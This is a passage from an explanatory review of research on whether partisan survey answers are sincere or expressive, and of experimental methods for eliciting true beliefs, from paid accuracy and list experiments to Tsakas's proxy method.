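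Peterson and Iyengar interpreted the part of the divide that remained, which was most of it, as sincere. They reached a similar conclusion about the coronavirus in July 2020. In *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* (2022), partisan differences in beliefs about the virus hardly changed when wrong answers cost respondents money. Disagreement was smaller among people worried about catching the virus, but larger among the elderly, who were in more danger. Under Bullock and colleagues' model, some of those who disagreed may just have been unsure. Peterson told PsyPost, in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020), that on some topics the consequences of being wrong might be serious enough to shrink the divisions further.

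An experiment by Berinsky, which Bullock and Lenz review, rewarded a particular answer rather than a correct one. Some respondents could finish the survey five minutes sooner if they denied that Barack Obama was a Muslim. Among Republicans, 42% of those given this offer said that he was, compared with 44% of those not given it. Bullock and Lenz estimate from another study that the time saved might have been worth about $3. Either most of these Republicans believed the rumour, or repeating it was worth more to them than five minutes. Some may also have seen the offer as an insulting bribe and resisted it.

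### Forty-four studies together

A 2026 reanalysis gives the best estimate of how much such methods matter. It pooled the raw data from 44 American studies, with about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people, and scored them all the same way. The studies tested 52 treatments intended to make answers less partisan, including payments, appeals for honesty and more indirect methods. The treatments reduced the gap between the average Democrat's and the average Republican's answers by about a quarter, from about 19% of the scale to about 14%.

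Political scientists call the excess "expressive responding", survey answers that are more partisan than people's underlying perceptions. The term covers both deliberate misreporting and congenial inference, so the estimate doesn't depend on which of them produced the excess.

| Technique | Result |
|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers (23 treatments) | Gap falls by about 6 points, or a third |
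| Requests or pledges to answer honestly or accurately (9 studies) | Gap falls by about 2 points |
| Letting people first answer a question they would rather have been asked (12 studies) | Gap falls by about 2 points, with wide variation |
| List experiments, which hide individual answers | No detectable effect |
| Questions with an undeniable answer, or answers checked against records | Strong evidence of expressive responding, from very few studies |

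The average effect of payment is well below the 50% to 60% found in the two pioneering studies, and further below the two-thirds to three-quarters that Rholes and Wabitsch estimated for inflation forecasts. Topic may explain some of the difference. The evidence for expressive responding was especially strong on the economy, guns and immigration, and weakest on the coronavirus, where Peterson and Iyengar had also found little. But most of the studies covered one topic with one technique, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from either.

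It's also unclear whether paying people to be accurate works better than asking them to be. In the three experiments that compared the two directly, payment did no better in two and much better in the third. Nor is there convincing evidence that larger payments have larger effects, although few experiments have varied the amount. Such evidence would be the most direct support for the simple model in which people weigh money against the pleasure of cheering for their side.

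Both explanations imply that treatment should have a larger effect on strong partisans, who have more reason to defend their side. The gap fell by 4.9 points among strong partisans and 3.2 among people who only leaned toward a party, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Strong partisans were further apart to begin with, so in both groups the gap fell by roughly a fifth. Educated people should also respond more, since they are more likely to know which answer helps their party. In fact the reduction was 5.8 points among people with a high-school education or less and 4.4 among those with graduate degrees. (Prior and colleagues did find the largest effects among people who knew a lot about politics, which is a different thing from education.)

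These results support neither theory well, and stronger results would not have helped to choose between them because both predict the same pattern. The remaining gap of 14% is also hard to interpret. Some treatments were probably too weak to stop all the cheering, which would make the true share of expressive responding higher than a quarter. Lookups and attempts to please the researcher would instead make the estimate too high.

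Democrats and Republicans also agreed more than the debate might suggest. Across questions that researchers had mostly chosen because they expected partisan disagreement, the two parties' average answers had a correlation of 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it. If Democrats gave a high answer to a question, Republicans usually did too.

### Whether the paid answer is the one that matters

Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, dispute the hopeful conclusion that partisans know the facts and will act on them when it matters. They consider the evidence for insincere answers limited and ambiguous. They also argue that when a treatment makes answers less partisan, this is often because the stated beliefs were interchangeable justifications for a fixed allegiance. Paying someone to drop one justification doesn't change the allegiance, which still guides their behaviour.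 For example, a Donald Trump supporter who insincerely says that the 2020 election was stolen may still act on the loyalty that led him to say it.

Bullock and colleagues' own data lend this some support. In their 2008 survey, unpaid respondents' factual answers predicted how they planned to vote better than the answers of respondents paid for accuracy did. A one-standard-deviation shift toward answers that favoured the Democrats went with a 22-point higher probability of voting for Obama among unpaid respondents, compared with 13 points among those paid for accuracy.

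But an answer can predict a vote even if the respondent doesn't believe it. A loyal Democrat will vote for Obama and may also exaggerate the economy's troubles under Bush. Loyalty causes both, so her unpaid answer predicts her vote partly because it measures her loyalty. Payment reduces the effect of loyalty on her answer, which weakens the prediction even if the paid answer is closer to what she believes. And someone who doesn't believe the election was stolen should not be counted as a believer just because he acts like one.

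Malka and Adelman's point is stronger if the cause is congenial inference. Voters are not paid to be accurate, so a voter who judges the economy by whatever comes to mind first in a survey will do the same at the polling station. Her unpaid answer may therefore be the better guide to the judgment she acts on. A researcher who wants to know what information has reached her should still pay for accuracy, because congenial inference and deliberate misreporting both make her seem less well informed than she is.

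### How to pay

In laboratory studies, beliefs reported under scoring rules predict people's own later behaviour better than unpaid answers do, although they are no more accurate. Better prediction is a reason to pay participants, but the result also depends on how they understand the payment.

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* tested this by asking participants for a probability they already knew. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson told students the chance that the computer had selected a red urn, such as 80%, and then asked them for that chance. Under the binarized rule, each answer determined the student's chances of winning $8. About 60 students saw exactly how each possible report would change their chances, and another 60 were told only that honest reporting gave them the best chance of winning. When the true figure was not 50%, 52.8% of answers were wrong in the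 group that saw the details, compared with 20.3% in the other group.

The wrong answers in the informed group leaned toward 50%, probably because of the numbers on the screen. With a true chance of 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. A report of 70% wins 91% and 51% of the time. The lower report looks attractive because it gives up 5 percentage points if the urn is red to gain 15 if it is blue, but red is four times as likely, so the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. A calculator for the overall chance reduced wrong answers to 39.8%. Another group of students learned about the incentives only from the results of each round, and their wrong answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

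In a study of motivated reasoning, a pull toward the middle blurs the results and also creates false signs of bias. Someone who privately gives herself a 20% chance of being in the top half but reports 35% will look as if she is flattering herself, while someone who believes 80% but reports 65% will look modest. Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more confident than women about winning a contest. The difference appeared only when participants did not see the details of the payment rule.

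Healy failed to reproduce the effect of explaining the rule, which leaves some doubt about how general the effect is. Still, it is easy to tell participants that honesty gives them the best chance and to offer the formula on request. In the uninformed group, one student out of 60 asked for it. The drawback is that someone like Clara can't weigh the pleasure of a high number against a penalty she doesn't know. She may think the penalty for exaggerating is far larger than it is and answer honestly at any stakes. An experimenter who varies the stakes should therefore make the change obvious, for example by announcing how likely the question is to count, without showing the chances for every report.

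A payment can also be too easy to ignore. Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue (2022), in *Stepping Stone*, studied people's beliefs about how many others had given to charity. Without payment for accuracy, people who had given nothing said that giving was rare, which made their own choice look normal. A simple accuracy payment did not reduce this bias, but the bias disappeared under another paid method that made it more obvious how much money an accurate prediction would earn.

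An experimenter who had used only the simple payment might have concluded that non-donors sincerely believed giving was rare. Some probably do honestly judge others by themselves, but they should have done so under both payment methods. The result suggests that the bias depended on how much people focused on the reward. It can't show whether the more prominent payment stopped them from making excuses they didn't believe or from convincing themselves that their excuses were true.

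The format of the question also matters. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares two ways of running a matching-probabilities method. In one, people state a number. In the other, called the clock format here, the known chance of winning rises over time, and people choose when to switch to it. When enough participants are naive about the rules, the clock format measures beliefs more accurately, partly because more people follow their best strategy under it.

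Paying for beliefs about a task can also change how people do the task. If the quiz-taker earns money for correctly predicting her own rank, she can predict a low one and then make it come true by answering badly. *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion* (2026) proposes a payment rule that prevents this, in which the experimenter asks what she would expect for each answer she might have given, including the ones she did not choose. With a simple quiz, the experimenter can avoid most of the problem by not mentioning the prediction until the quiz is over.

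## Changing the audience and checking answers against facts

An experimenter can avoid the side effects of paying more for accuracy by keeping the payment the same and changing who hears the answer. If people have the same evidence and the same money at stake but rate themselves more highly in front of others, the audience must be affecting what they say. The experimenter can also ask about something respondents must already know, so that a false answer can be detected directly.

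### Answering in front of other people

Ewers and Zimmermann (2015), in *Image and Misreporting*, compared what people say about their own performance in private and in front of a group. In their 2012 working paper, 143 people at a laboratory in Bonn introduced themselves to one another and then answered 20 general-knowledge questions. Afterwards they assessed whether they had done better or worse than the average of 95 other quiz-takers, and earned €5 if they were right. One group only entered this assessment on a computer. A second group knew that they would also have to stand up, give their name and announce their assessment to the room. A third group did the same, and the experimenter then told the room whether each assessment was correct.

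| Share who said "better than average" | Private | Announced | Announced, then checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 68% | 56% |
| Fewer than 13 questions right | 27% | 57% | 10% |
| More than 15 questions right | 69% | 72% | 93% |

The audience raised the share claiming to be better than average by 20 percentage points. This difference was just short of conventional statistical significance in the simplest test, and clearer in regressions that controlled for people's scores. In the published version, announced answers were also significantly higher than those the experimenter checked in public.

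Ewers and Zimmermann's model adds the pleasure of looking clever to the €5 prize. Let m be the chance a person gives herself of being above average, and D the difference in ability that listeners infer between someone who says "better" and someone who says "worse". She will say "better" whenever

α·β·D > 5(1 − 2m),

where α is how much she cares about her image and β is how much the setting brings it into play. With m at 40%, saying "better" costs her €1 on average, so she needs to value the approval at more than that. With m at 50%, it costs her nothing. The 20-point shift therefore shows how many answers changed, but not how far they were from people's beliefs.

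If the experimenter is about to reveal the truth, D should fall to zero and people should answer as they would in private. Overall they roughly did, since 56% and 48% are not reliably different. But public checking also seems to have made answers more accurate. High scorers were 83 percentage points more likely than low scorers to say "better" when the room would hear the truth, but only 42 points more likely in private. Perhaps people thought harder when they might be embarrassed, or perhaps some of the private answers were already flattering or modest. The groups of high and low scorers were small, so chance may also explain some of the difference.

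The audience could have changed beliefs as well as reports, because people who expect to make a claim in public may first convince themselves of it. To check for this, an experimenter needs both a private and a public answer from the same person. In *Self-Presentation*, Cao and Papadokonstantaki collected both from 484 people in groups of three to five. Participants said how likely they were to be in the top half of their group on an intelligence test, and in the top half for attractiveness as judged by the others. They first told only the experimenters, then the group.

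On the intelligence test, 18% of participants gave the group a higher figure than they had given privately, and 21% gave a lower one. People who privately said 20% told the group about 29% on average, and those who said 90% told it about 81%. Random variation would produce some of this pull toward the middle, since an unusually high first answer tends to be followed by a lower one. But the pull was less than half as strong when people judged which of two suitcases cost more, a question that has little to do with pride. Participants who privately learned that they were certainly in the top half still understated this to the group, so self-doubt cannot be the whole explanation. Some said they did not want to look arrogant.

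An experimenter who compares only average private and public answers could miss all this, because the boasting and the modesty largely cancel out.

### The audience that remains in private

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (*Overconfidence and Social Signalling*, 2013) also attribute overconfident answers to a wish to impress, but they compared personalities and did not vary the audience. In the 2010 working paper by Burks and colleagues, 1,063 trainee truck drivers took tests of reasoning or arithmetic and guessed which fifth of their group they would fall into, earning $2 for a correct guess. On the intelligence test, 33% of drivers below the median on a social dominance scale placed themselves in the top fifth, compared with 55% of those above the median. In both groups, 20% actually belonged there.

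Burks and colleagues tested two other explanations for overconfidence. The first was that the drivers reasoned correctly from shared starting assumptions and answered honestly. In that case, drivers who placed themselves in a given fifth should have belonged to that fifth more often than to any other, but this was often not so. The second was that people stay overconfident by avoiding bad news. Drivers who already thought well of themselves should then have been less willing to learn their results, but they were more willing.

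The wish to impress is therefore the best of the three explanations, though the evidence for it is only a correlation. Socially dominant people may sincerely overrate themselves. Burks and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, writing that their theory implies "a bias in judgement, strategic lying, or both".

It's also unclear whom the drivers would have been trying to impress. Their employer would not see their individual answers, but the researchers would. Ewers and Zimmermann therefore suggest double-blind procedures, in which the experimenter cannot connect an answer with a person. The Zurich bribery experiment used sealed envelopes and random identity numbers for the same purpose.

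Participants still know their own answers, however, even when nobody else can see them. Ewers and Zimmermann point out that their model also works if the audience is the participant's later self. Next month she may remember saying that she did better than average but forget the doubts she had at the time, so a flattering answer today improves her future opinion of herself. Clara, who enjoys giving a high number, would also report 60% if nobody else could see her answer.

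The people who will read the results are also an audience for political surveys. A respondent who wants the poll to make the president look bad can still misreport when answering anonymously. So if answers change when other people leave the room, those people were influencing them, but answers that stay the same may still be insincere.

### Questions whose answers people must know

A wrong answer usually doesn't show whether the person knew it was wrong. In *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, Schaffner and Luks (2018) used a political question that people could hardly get wrong out of ignorance. Donald Trump had claimed that his 2017 inauguration drew a larger crowd than Barack Obama's in 2009. Schaffner and Luks showed people a photograph of each crowd and asked which one contained more people. Obama's crowd was obviously bigger, but about 15% of Republicans chose the other photograph,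 compared with 4% of Democrats.

The method assumes that anyone who looks at the pictures and answers honestly will get it right. Inattentive people may still click on the wrong photograph, but the Democrats' 4% roughly measures how often that happens. The difference of about 11 points between Republicans and Democrats is then strong evidence that some Republicans knowingly gave a false answer. Distrust of the media doesn't explain it well, because the question was about what the photographs showed. The researchers argue in Good Authority's *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* that a wrong answer could really only come from supporting one's side. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024) reports that Ross and Levy later repeated the test and again found Republicans more likely to choose the wrong photograph, though the effect was smaller.

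Few disputed claims are this easy to check by eye, and both American studies that use the method concern the same two crowds. If researchers applied it to a claim that someone could sincerely believe, such as a rumour about a politician's religion, they would count every believer as a liar.

People should also know what they did in the past, which official records sometimes show. *The Effects of Elite Cue-Taking* (Smith, Shino and colleagues, 2021) surveyed registered voters in Florida in July 2020, while Trump was attacking voting by mail, and matched their answers to the state's voting records. The analysis covered 4,141 people who had voted by mail in both the 2016 and 2018 general elections. Of the Republicans among them who supported Trump and were not worried about catching the coronavirus, an estimated 31% said they usually voted in person.

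After controlling for party, ideology and other characteristics, supporting Trump nearly tripled the odds of this false answer. Among people who had also voted by mail in both August primaries, it multiplied the odds by about seven, although that estimate is less precise. Those voters had the least reason to be confused about what they "usually" did. Trump supporters who had always voted in person were no more likely than anyone else to misstate their method, so generally poor memory does not explain the result.

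This method assumes that people remember how they voted. In their 2021 draft, Smith and colleagues deliberately wrote "misremember" rather than "misreport". Three of them published the study in 2022 as *Lying for Trump?*. Their records show that the answers were false, but a Trump supporter who only vaguely remembered the last two elections might sincerely believe she had used the voting method her side approved of. Lying seems more likely for someone who had used a mail ballot four times in four years.

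The survey also asked how people planned to vote that November. Trump supporters were more likely to vote by mail after saying they would vote in person, but this is weaker evidence of misreporting. Three days after the survey closed, Trump announced that voting by mail was safe in Florida, which gave his supporters a good reason to change their plans.

Researchers can use this approach only when a record exists for each person, the law allows access to it, and the fact is memorable and politically charged. According to PsyPost's *Study reveals lying for Trump trend among mail-in voters in Florida* (2024), the researchers think it is too soon to say whether the pattern is unique to Trump or to Republicans. Laboratory experimenters have more freedom because they can tell participants the answer before asking for it. Cao and Papadokonstantaki did this by telling participants that they were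 in the top half.

### Hiding the answer, or asking another question first

When respondents could sincerely hold a belief, researchers have to look for misreporting indirectly. One method is the list experiment, which lets people agree with a statement without revealing that they agree. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, used it to study the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election. They showed one group four statements, such as "I voted in the election", and asked only how many were true for each person. A second group saw the same four plus "Joe Biden only won the election due to voter fraud".

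The first group agreed with 1.173 statements on average and the second with 1.455. Since the groups were randomly chosen, the extra 0.282 must come from the added statement, so about 28% of respondents agreed with it. Among Republicans, the list method gave 52.7%, while 55% of those asked directly agreed. The 2.3-point difference has a standard error of 5 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no exaggeration to about 12 points. List experiments need very large samples because the other statements add so much noise.

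List experiments also address only one motive for misreporting, the fear of disapproval. Hiding individual answers should help if a Republican says the election was stolen because friends or interviewers might disapprove of any other answer. But if she says so because she likes saying it, or wants the poll to show it, she can still include the statement in her count. List experiments did not detect misreporting in the pooled American studies, but for this reason that result is weak evidence that people are sincere.

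Another method starts from the idea that people sometimes answer the question they wish someone had asked. Graham and Yair use an example from Gal and Rucker's research, in which a restaurant has good food and terrible service. A customer who can rate only the food may mark it down to punish the waiters, but will rate it more fairly if she can also rate the service. Yair and Huber found that people rate members of the other political party as less physically attractive, and that the difference shrinks considerably when they can also rate the person's values.

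For this to work, the researcher must guess what people want to say. The added question could also change answers for other reasons. For example, a customer asked only about the food may have sincerely counted the service too, and a separate service rating makes it clearer that "food" means only the food. Still, the method adds no reward for accuracy, so harder thinking is less likely to explain a change in answers than when the researcher pays for accuracy.

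### Whether people meant it about the 2020 election

Graham and Yair combined these methods with requests for honesty and with bets, in four online surveys between November 2020 and September 2021. The table shows Republicans' scores, which run from 0 (sure that Biden would have won anyway) to 100 (sure that fraud decided the result).

| Method | Asked in the ordinary way | With the method |
|---|---|---|
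| Request to answer honestly | Score of 40.4 | 39.9 |
| The same request, with a remark that some people give answers they don't believe | Score of 40.4 | 42.3 |
| List experiment | 55.0% agreed | 52.7% |
| First asking how much fraud there was | Score of 50.6 | 51.4 |
| First asking whether electing Biden was the right decision | Score of 50.6 | 51.4 |
| Bet in November 2020 that Trump would still be president on 21 January | 26.6% expected it | 20.9% |
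| Bet in July 2021 that Trump would return to office by the end of August | 14.9% expected it | 14.5% |

Only the November bet produced a statistically clear reduction. About a fifth of the Republicans who had predicted that Trump would stay in office switched when they chose a ticket for a prize draw. Graham and Yair conclude that nearly everyone who endorses the fraud claim in a survey believes it.

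The bets gave respondents no reason to guess what the researcher thought was correct, since both sides would agree on who was president on a given date. But such bets measure beliefs about who will be president, not about whether the election was stolen. Someone can think it was stolen and still expect the courts to do nothing about it.

The stakes were also tiny. With one $100 prize among about a thousand people, a ticket was worth roughly ten cents. A Republican who gave Trump a 30% chance would have lost about four cents on average by choosing the Trump ticket. But the draw entries in Bullock and colleagues' 2008 survey were worth only a few cents more and still had a large effect.

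Each method has a different weakness. A person who ignores a request for honesty might still respond to a bet, and one who fears disapproval might be more candid when a list hides her answer. None of the methods produced a sizeable drop in endorsement, which is good evidence that most endorsers were sincere, though it comes from a single online marketplace.

Sincere people can still be unsure. About half of the Republicans who endorsed the fraud claim said it was "definitely" true, and the other half said "probably". When Graham and Yair asked again in a second survey, those who had said "definitely" scored 91 on average, so their confidence lasted. This doesn't prove they were sincere, because a loyal partisan can give the same insincere answer twice.

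Sincerity does not show that a belief was motivated. A Republican may believe there was fraud because she heard about it every day from leaders and broadcasters she trusted.

### Invented rumours and unpublished statistics

People may have heard a real rumour many times, and some have probably heard the rebuttals too. Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025) avoided this in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle* by making up false claims. Some criticised the respondent's own political side, and others were similar but criticised the opposing side. In eight rounds of surveys during and after the 2020 campaign, people said whether they had come across each claim and whether they believed it. Someone answering out of loyalty should endorse the attacks on opponents and reject those on her own side.

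People treated the two kinds of claim much alike, and Garrett and colleagues conclude that answers given out of loyalty are relatively rare. Partisan bias rose modestly near the election, and they found little difference in belief between Republicans and Democrats.

The similarity also counts against motivated reasoning, at least about these claims, because a person who wants to think badly of opponents should find attacks on them more believable. For the same reason, either process could explain the rise near the election. The result may not carry over to famous claims, such as the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. Endorsing that claim had an obvious partisan meaning, but no politician had ever repeated the invented ones, so endorsing them was a poor way to show loyalty.

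After Trump returned to office in 2025, Democrats quickly became gloomier about the economy and Republicans more cheerful. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released. A randomly chosen group could earn $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus and 0.38 with it, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

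Graham also looked at how people reached their answers. Those who could earn the bonus took longer and were more likely to leave the survey page, perhaps to look something up, so the bonus made them try harder. Participants also wrote down their thoughts before predicting, and the bonus made little difference to what they wrote. It should have narrowed the partisan gap if people had been hiding their real views, or made their reasoning more even-handed if they had been giving hasty partisan answers. Neither effect was clear, so most of the disagreement was probably sincere.

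This seems to conflict with the large effect of payment that Rholes and Wabitsch found in March 2025. But their result depended heavily on extreme answers, and they paid more for closer forecasts. Graham paid $2 only for a correct figure, which gives a partisan less reason to tone down a wild guess if the new guess would still be wrong. Graham accepts that the experiment cannot rule out a small effect.

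## Correcting for what the outcome itself is worth to the respondent

Higher stakes and a smaller audience can expose Clara, who likes giving a high number, but neither helps with Beth, who values the prize more if she did well. Economists have proposed several ways to measure or cancel this difference in value. The one with the most laboratory evidence addresses a narrower motive, the pleasure of winning through one's own ability.

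### Betting on oneself

Under matching probabilities, people can win by betting on themselves or by playing a lottery, and many prefer to bet on themselves even when the chances are equal. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020) describes experiments by Heath and Tversky in which people answered questions, said how likely each answer was to be right, and then chose between betting on the answer and taking a lottery with that same chance of winning. In fields they knew well, they tended to bet on their answers. In one experiment this cost them as much as 15% of their earnings, though overconfidence may explain part of the loss.

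Dora, a fourth quiz-taker, believes she has a 50% chance of being in the top half. The prize is worth 1 to her if she wins it in the lottery and 1 + c if she wins it by having done well. When she reports r, the computer's number falls below r with probability r, and she then bets on herself. Otherwise she gets a lottery whose chance of winning is (1 + r)/2 on average. With m for her belief, her expected utility is

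r·m·(1 + c) + (1 − r)(1 + r)/2,

which is highest when

r = m(1 + c).

If c is 0.2, Dora reports 60%. Beth would value the prize more if she were in the top half, even if it came from the lottery, but Dora cares how she wins it. Raising the stakes by doubling the chance that the question counts won't expose her either. It doubles her chance of winning by her own performance along with her chance of winning the money, so she still reports 60%. The binarized rule has the same weakness, because a report above 50% also increases the share of cases in which she wins only if she did well.

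### Replacing the lottery with a second task

Benoît and colleagues removed this incentive by making every way of winning depend on the person's own performance. Their participants were 610 students in Amsterdam and Munich, who took part online in 2020. The students first tried to reproduce ten strings of digits that appeared briefly on a screen, and learned how many they had got right. They then answered three sample questions from a logic quiz, reported their chance of finishing in the top half, and took the quiz. The prize was a ticket with a 30% chance of paying €20.

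About half of the students faced ordinary matching probabilities. For the others, a ticket from the lottery paid only if they had also got a randomly chosen string of digits right. The experimenters adjusted these tickets so that they were worth the same money as before. A student who had reproduced six of the ten strings got a ticket with a 50% chance of paying, and 60% of 50% is 30%. Dora's expected utility is now

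(1 + c)·[r·m + (1 − r²)/2].

Since 1 + c multiplies everything, it no longer affects her choice, and she reports m.

The experimenters left out 74 students who had reproduced fewer than three strings, because even a ticket that always paid could not make up for so low a success rate. Among the rest, the average report was 64.2% under the usual method and 54.5% under the new one. The first is about 18% higher than the second, so c is estimated at about 18%. If the right average is 50%, the usual method made students look 14.2 points overconfident, and the new method removed 9.7 of those points, or 68%.

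The 2020 version says "at least 68%" because someone like Clara still has a reason to exaggerate under the new method. The remaining 4.5 points may therefore include some exaggeration, and the average belief may be lower than 54.5%. The abstract of the published version (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2022) gives the same two percentages but omits "at least".

### How far the 18% depends on the model

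The 9.7-point difference does not depend on any formula. It is also not due to a few extreme answers, since reports under the usual method were higher across the whole range. State-dependent utility of Beth's kind can't explain it, because she would give the same report under both methods, which also means that the new method does not correct her report.

However, the new method is more complicated, and confusion could pull answers toward the middle, as *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* found for the binarized rule. This pull alone would lower an average of 64%. Students had to answer five questions about the rules correctly before continuing, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

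Calling the difference an 18% preference for betting on oneself also requires assuming that students enjoyed winning through the digit task exactly as much as winning through the quiz. If they didn't, the ratio of the average reports measures the pleasure of winning through the digit task. Benoît and colleagues think students might enjoy winning through the digit task less, because they had already finished it and the computer picked the string at random. If so, the usual method would inflate beliefs by more than 18%.

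But the opposite is also possible, because students knew how well they had done on the digits, with an average success rate of about 70%, and had not yet taken the quiz. In the extreme case, they would get no special pleasure from winning through the quiz but would value a win through the digits 18% more than an ordinary one. The usual method would then be accurate, the true average belief would be 64%, and the new method would be biased. This is unlikely given the earlier evidence that people like betting on their answers, but the experiment alone cannot exclude it. A third group betting on a different second task would help test it.

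Other data suggest that the size of the effect varies. The same students later estimated their chances of answering particular questions correctly, without comparing themselves to others, and the usual method raised the average estimate by only 3 points. They may have been tired by then, and the prize was different. In 2018 the team had also run a similar experiment with 313 people but discarded it because a programming error left participants with wrong or missing information about their digit scores. The effect there was in the same direction but smaller.

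Dividing every report from matching probabilities by 1.18 would therefore be a mistake. In the earlier quiz experiment by Benoît, Dubra and Moore, the best-calibrated students correctly predicted a 71% success rate. Dividing that by 1.18 gives a belief of 60%, which would make them look underconfident.

### Betting on having done badly

In a second experiment, Benoît and colleagues tested whether people like any bet on their own performance, or only bets on having done well. After a quiz, 196 students reported their chances under one of three versions of matching probabilities. Students who could bet on being in the top half gave themselves a 66.2% chance of being there. The answers of those who could bet on being in the bottom half implied a 67.9% chance of being in the top half, and the figure was 66.7% for those whose bet was decided by a coin. The differences could easily be due to chance.

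A general taste for betting on one's own performance should have raised reports of being in the top half in the first group and lowered them in the second. Benoît and colleagues conclude that people dislike being paid for doing badly exactly as much as they like being paid for doing well. They acknowledge that the second experiment alone could be explained more simply by students having no such preferences, but they reject that explanation based on the first experiment.

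State-dependent utility is another possible explanation. If being in the top half makes the prize worth more to a student, however she wins it, she gives the same answer whichever side she bets on. So would someone who adds ten points to her answer out of vanity, or someone who sincerely overrates herself. The second experiment is therefore consistent with almost every explanation of overconfidence except a liking for all bets on oneself.

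### Side bets inside and outside the experiment

Experimenters can accidentally create a stake in the answer. Suppose a quiz pays a bonus for finishing in the top half and a separate sum for an accurate forecast of whether one will. A cautious participant can insure herself by reporting a low chance of finishing in the top half, because she then earns more from the forecast if she misses the bonus. Economists call this hedging, and Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues examined it in *Belief elicitation in experiments* (2010).

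The usual remedy is to pay for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random. The respondent then never receives both the forecast payment and the bonus, so the forecast payment is worth the same to her whether she did well or badly. But random payment does not stop people from changing how they do the task. With the $10 quadratic rule and a $4 bonus, someone who thinks she has an even chance can expect $2 from the bonus and $7.50 from the forecast, or $9.50 in total. If she fails on purpose and forecasts failure, she gets $10 for certain. Paying for one task at random halves both expected totals, so failing still pays better on average.

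*Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) cites several discussions of this problem and an experiment by Rutström and Wilcox in which paying people for their beliefs changed how they played a repeated game. They may have played differently because they thought harder about their opponent, rather than because they wanted to manipulate the payment. In a repeated game, the experimenter also cannot wait until the task is over to announce the forecast.

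Stakes from outside the experiment are harder to deal with. Tsakas gives the example of a financial analyst who may already own the stock she is forecasting. If she does, she will probably understate the chance of a rise, like the quiz-taker with a scholarship at stake. Jaffray and Karni (1999) proposed measuring such hidden payments and then correcting for them. This takes a lot of data, and it works only if the stake is money, so it would not help with the paralysed man's wife, whose stake is her love for him.

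Jaffray and Karni's other method, like the one Karni published in the same year, uses increasingly large payments. Beth's dinner shows how this can work. Doubling the prize to $20 brought her report down from 60% to 56%. If the dinner adds 5 to the value of a $1,000 prize, she reports 50.1%. But if being in the top half makes every dollar worth one and a half times as much to her, she will report 60% whatever the prize, so a method of this kind has to assume that no respondent values money this way.

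### One more choice, between two coin tosses

*Identification of misreported beliefs* offers a less demanding test, which shows whether a report is too high or too low but not by how much. The experimenter must be able to do something that makes the state more likely. For a question about whether the Democratic candidate will win an election, this could be donating to her campaign.

The respondent first reports her belief under a binarized rule. She then chooses between two coin tosses:

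- Heads, she wins a prize and the campaign gets the donation. Tails, neither happens.
- Heads, she wins the prize. Tails, the campaign gets the donation.

Both tosses give her a 50% chance of the prize and the campaign a 50% chance of the donation. Her choice therefore cannot affect the candidate's prospects, and wanting the candidate to win gives her no reason to prefer either toss. The tosses differ only in whether the prize arrives together with the donation. If money is worth more to her after a victory, she should want the prize and the donation together. Tsakas proves that she prefers the first toss exactly when her report was above her belief, and the second exactly when it was below.

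Suppose a Democrat believes her candidate has a 50% chance of winning, and a dollar is worth 1.5 to her after a victory and 1 after a defeat. She reports 60%. If the donation would raise the candidate's chance to 52%, a $10 prize is worth 12.60 to her when it comes with the donation and 12.50 when it does not. She wins the prize half the time, so the first toss, where the prize comes with the donation, is worth 6.30 to her, and the second, where it does not, is worth 6.25.

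That difference is tiny, and two percentage points is already a generous estimate of what an experimenter's donation can do in a national election. Tsakas illustrates the test with a $10,000 prize and a $10,000 donation. With the sums used in laboratory experiments, small considerations that the model leaves out could easily determine the choice. For example, a respondent may like the second toss because somebody is sure to get something. The test suits events that an experimenter can influence substantially, such as another of Tsakas's examples, whether a young economist's paper gets into a good journal. The experimenter could promise that a prominent colleague would comment on the paper before submission.

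The proof also assumes that people misreport only because money is worth different amounts in different states. A partisan like Clara, who exaggerates because she enjoys it but values money equally after a victory or a defeat, should be indifferent between the tosses, so indifference doesn't prove honesty. The test can't distinguish Clara from Ann. It can distinguish Beth from Ann, but only if the experimenter lets people say they are indifferent, because a forced choice would make half of the honest respondents look like exaggerators and the other half like understaters.

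### The proxy method

Tsakas's later method aims to recover the belief itself. It uses a proxy, a second uncertain fact that is correlated with the state but does not matter to the respondent once she knows the state.

The paralysed man's wife privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering, though her bets suggest 90%. Suppose he now enters a trial of a promising drug. She knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo, but nobody tells her which he got. The experimenter asks her two questions:

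- If he recovers, how likely is it that he had the drug?
- If he stays paralysed, how likely is it that he had the drug?

The experimenter pays for the first answer only if he recovers and for the second only if he does not. A dollar may be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, but that is true whether he had the drug or the placebo. Within each question, this factor multiplies all her possible payoffs equally and doesn't change her best answer, so an ordinary scoring rule works.

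She answers 80% and 40%. Let λ be the chance she gives to his recovering now that he is in the trial. Her two answers, weighted by the chances of recovery and paralysis, must average out to the 50% she knows to be true:

0.80·λ + 0.40·(1 − λ) = 0.50.

So λ is 25%. Multiplying through gives her probability for each combination.

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 20% | 30% | 50% |
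| Placebo | 5% | 45% | 50% |

Her original belief was about a husband who was not taking the drug. She can treat the placebo as no treatment, so the bottom row gives that belief as 5% out of 50%, or 10%. The top row shows that she would raise it to 40% if she knew he had taken the drug.

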